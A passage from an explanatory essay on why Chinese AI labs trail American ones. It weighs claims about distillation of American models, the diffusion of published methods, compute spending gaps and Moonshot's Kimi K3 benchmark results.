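The two governments disagree about how much distillation matters. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in September 2026. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's gains. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique, and two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Lambert is closer to the last view, and doubts that restricting distillation would decide the balance between the two sides. Nobody has published a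 comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without American outputs, so the number of exchanges does not show how much distillation contributed.

### Why doesn't the follower pass the leader?

The main objection to this explanation is that diffusion accounts for catching up, but not for why American companies stay ahead. If methods reached everyone within months, a Chinese laboratory should sometimes make the next big discovery and take the lead, but none has done so on the ECI. Ho similarly argues that copying methods and distilling models can bring a follower close to the frontier, but that it has a chance to overtake the leader only if it invents better methods faster.

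One reply is that copying takes time even when the method is public. A follower that learns about a new pretraining method still has to complete a training run, which Ho puts at about three months, while the leader continues to improve. This explains why a follower lags, but not why the same country always makes the next advance.

Another reply is that Chinese companies publish more of their methods than American companies do. When DeepSeek publishes a better design, an American company can adopt it immediately and use it in a larger training run. A Chinese invention therefore gives its developer only a brief advantage over American rivals, while an American company may keep its own methods secret for months. This is a good explanation of why MLA and GRPO did not put China ahead, but it depends on American companies actually using Chinese methods, and there is little direct evidence that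 they do so in their closed models.

Ho attributes the lag to compute, because a company that can run more experiments will usually discover more. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Ho doubts that borrowed knowledge can make up for a difference that large. One economic study found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor measure of AI capability, but the finding suggests that the benefits of other companies' research are real but limited. Ho's argument is convincing, but it implies that the spread of methods only explains why the lag is short, and that compute explains why there is a lag at all.

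Some evidence also suggests that followers can overtake leaders. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' combined test of coding, research and office work. On the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot, reported, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and SemiAnalysis' staff still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.
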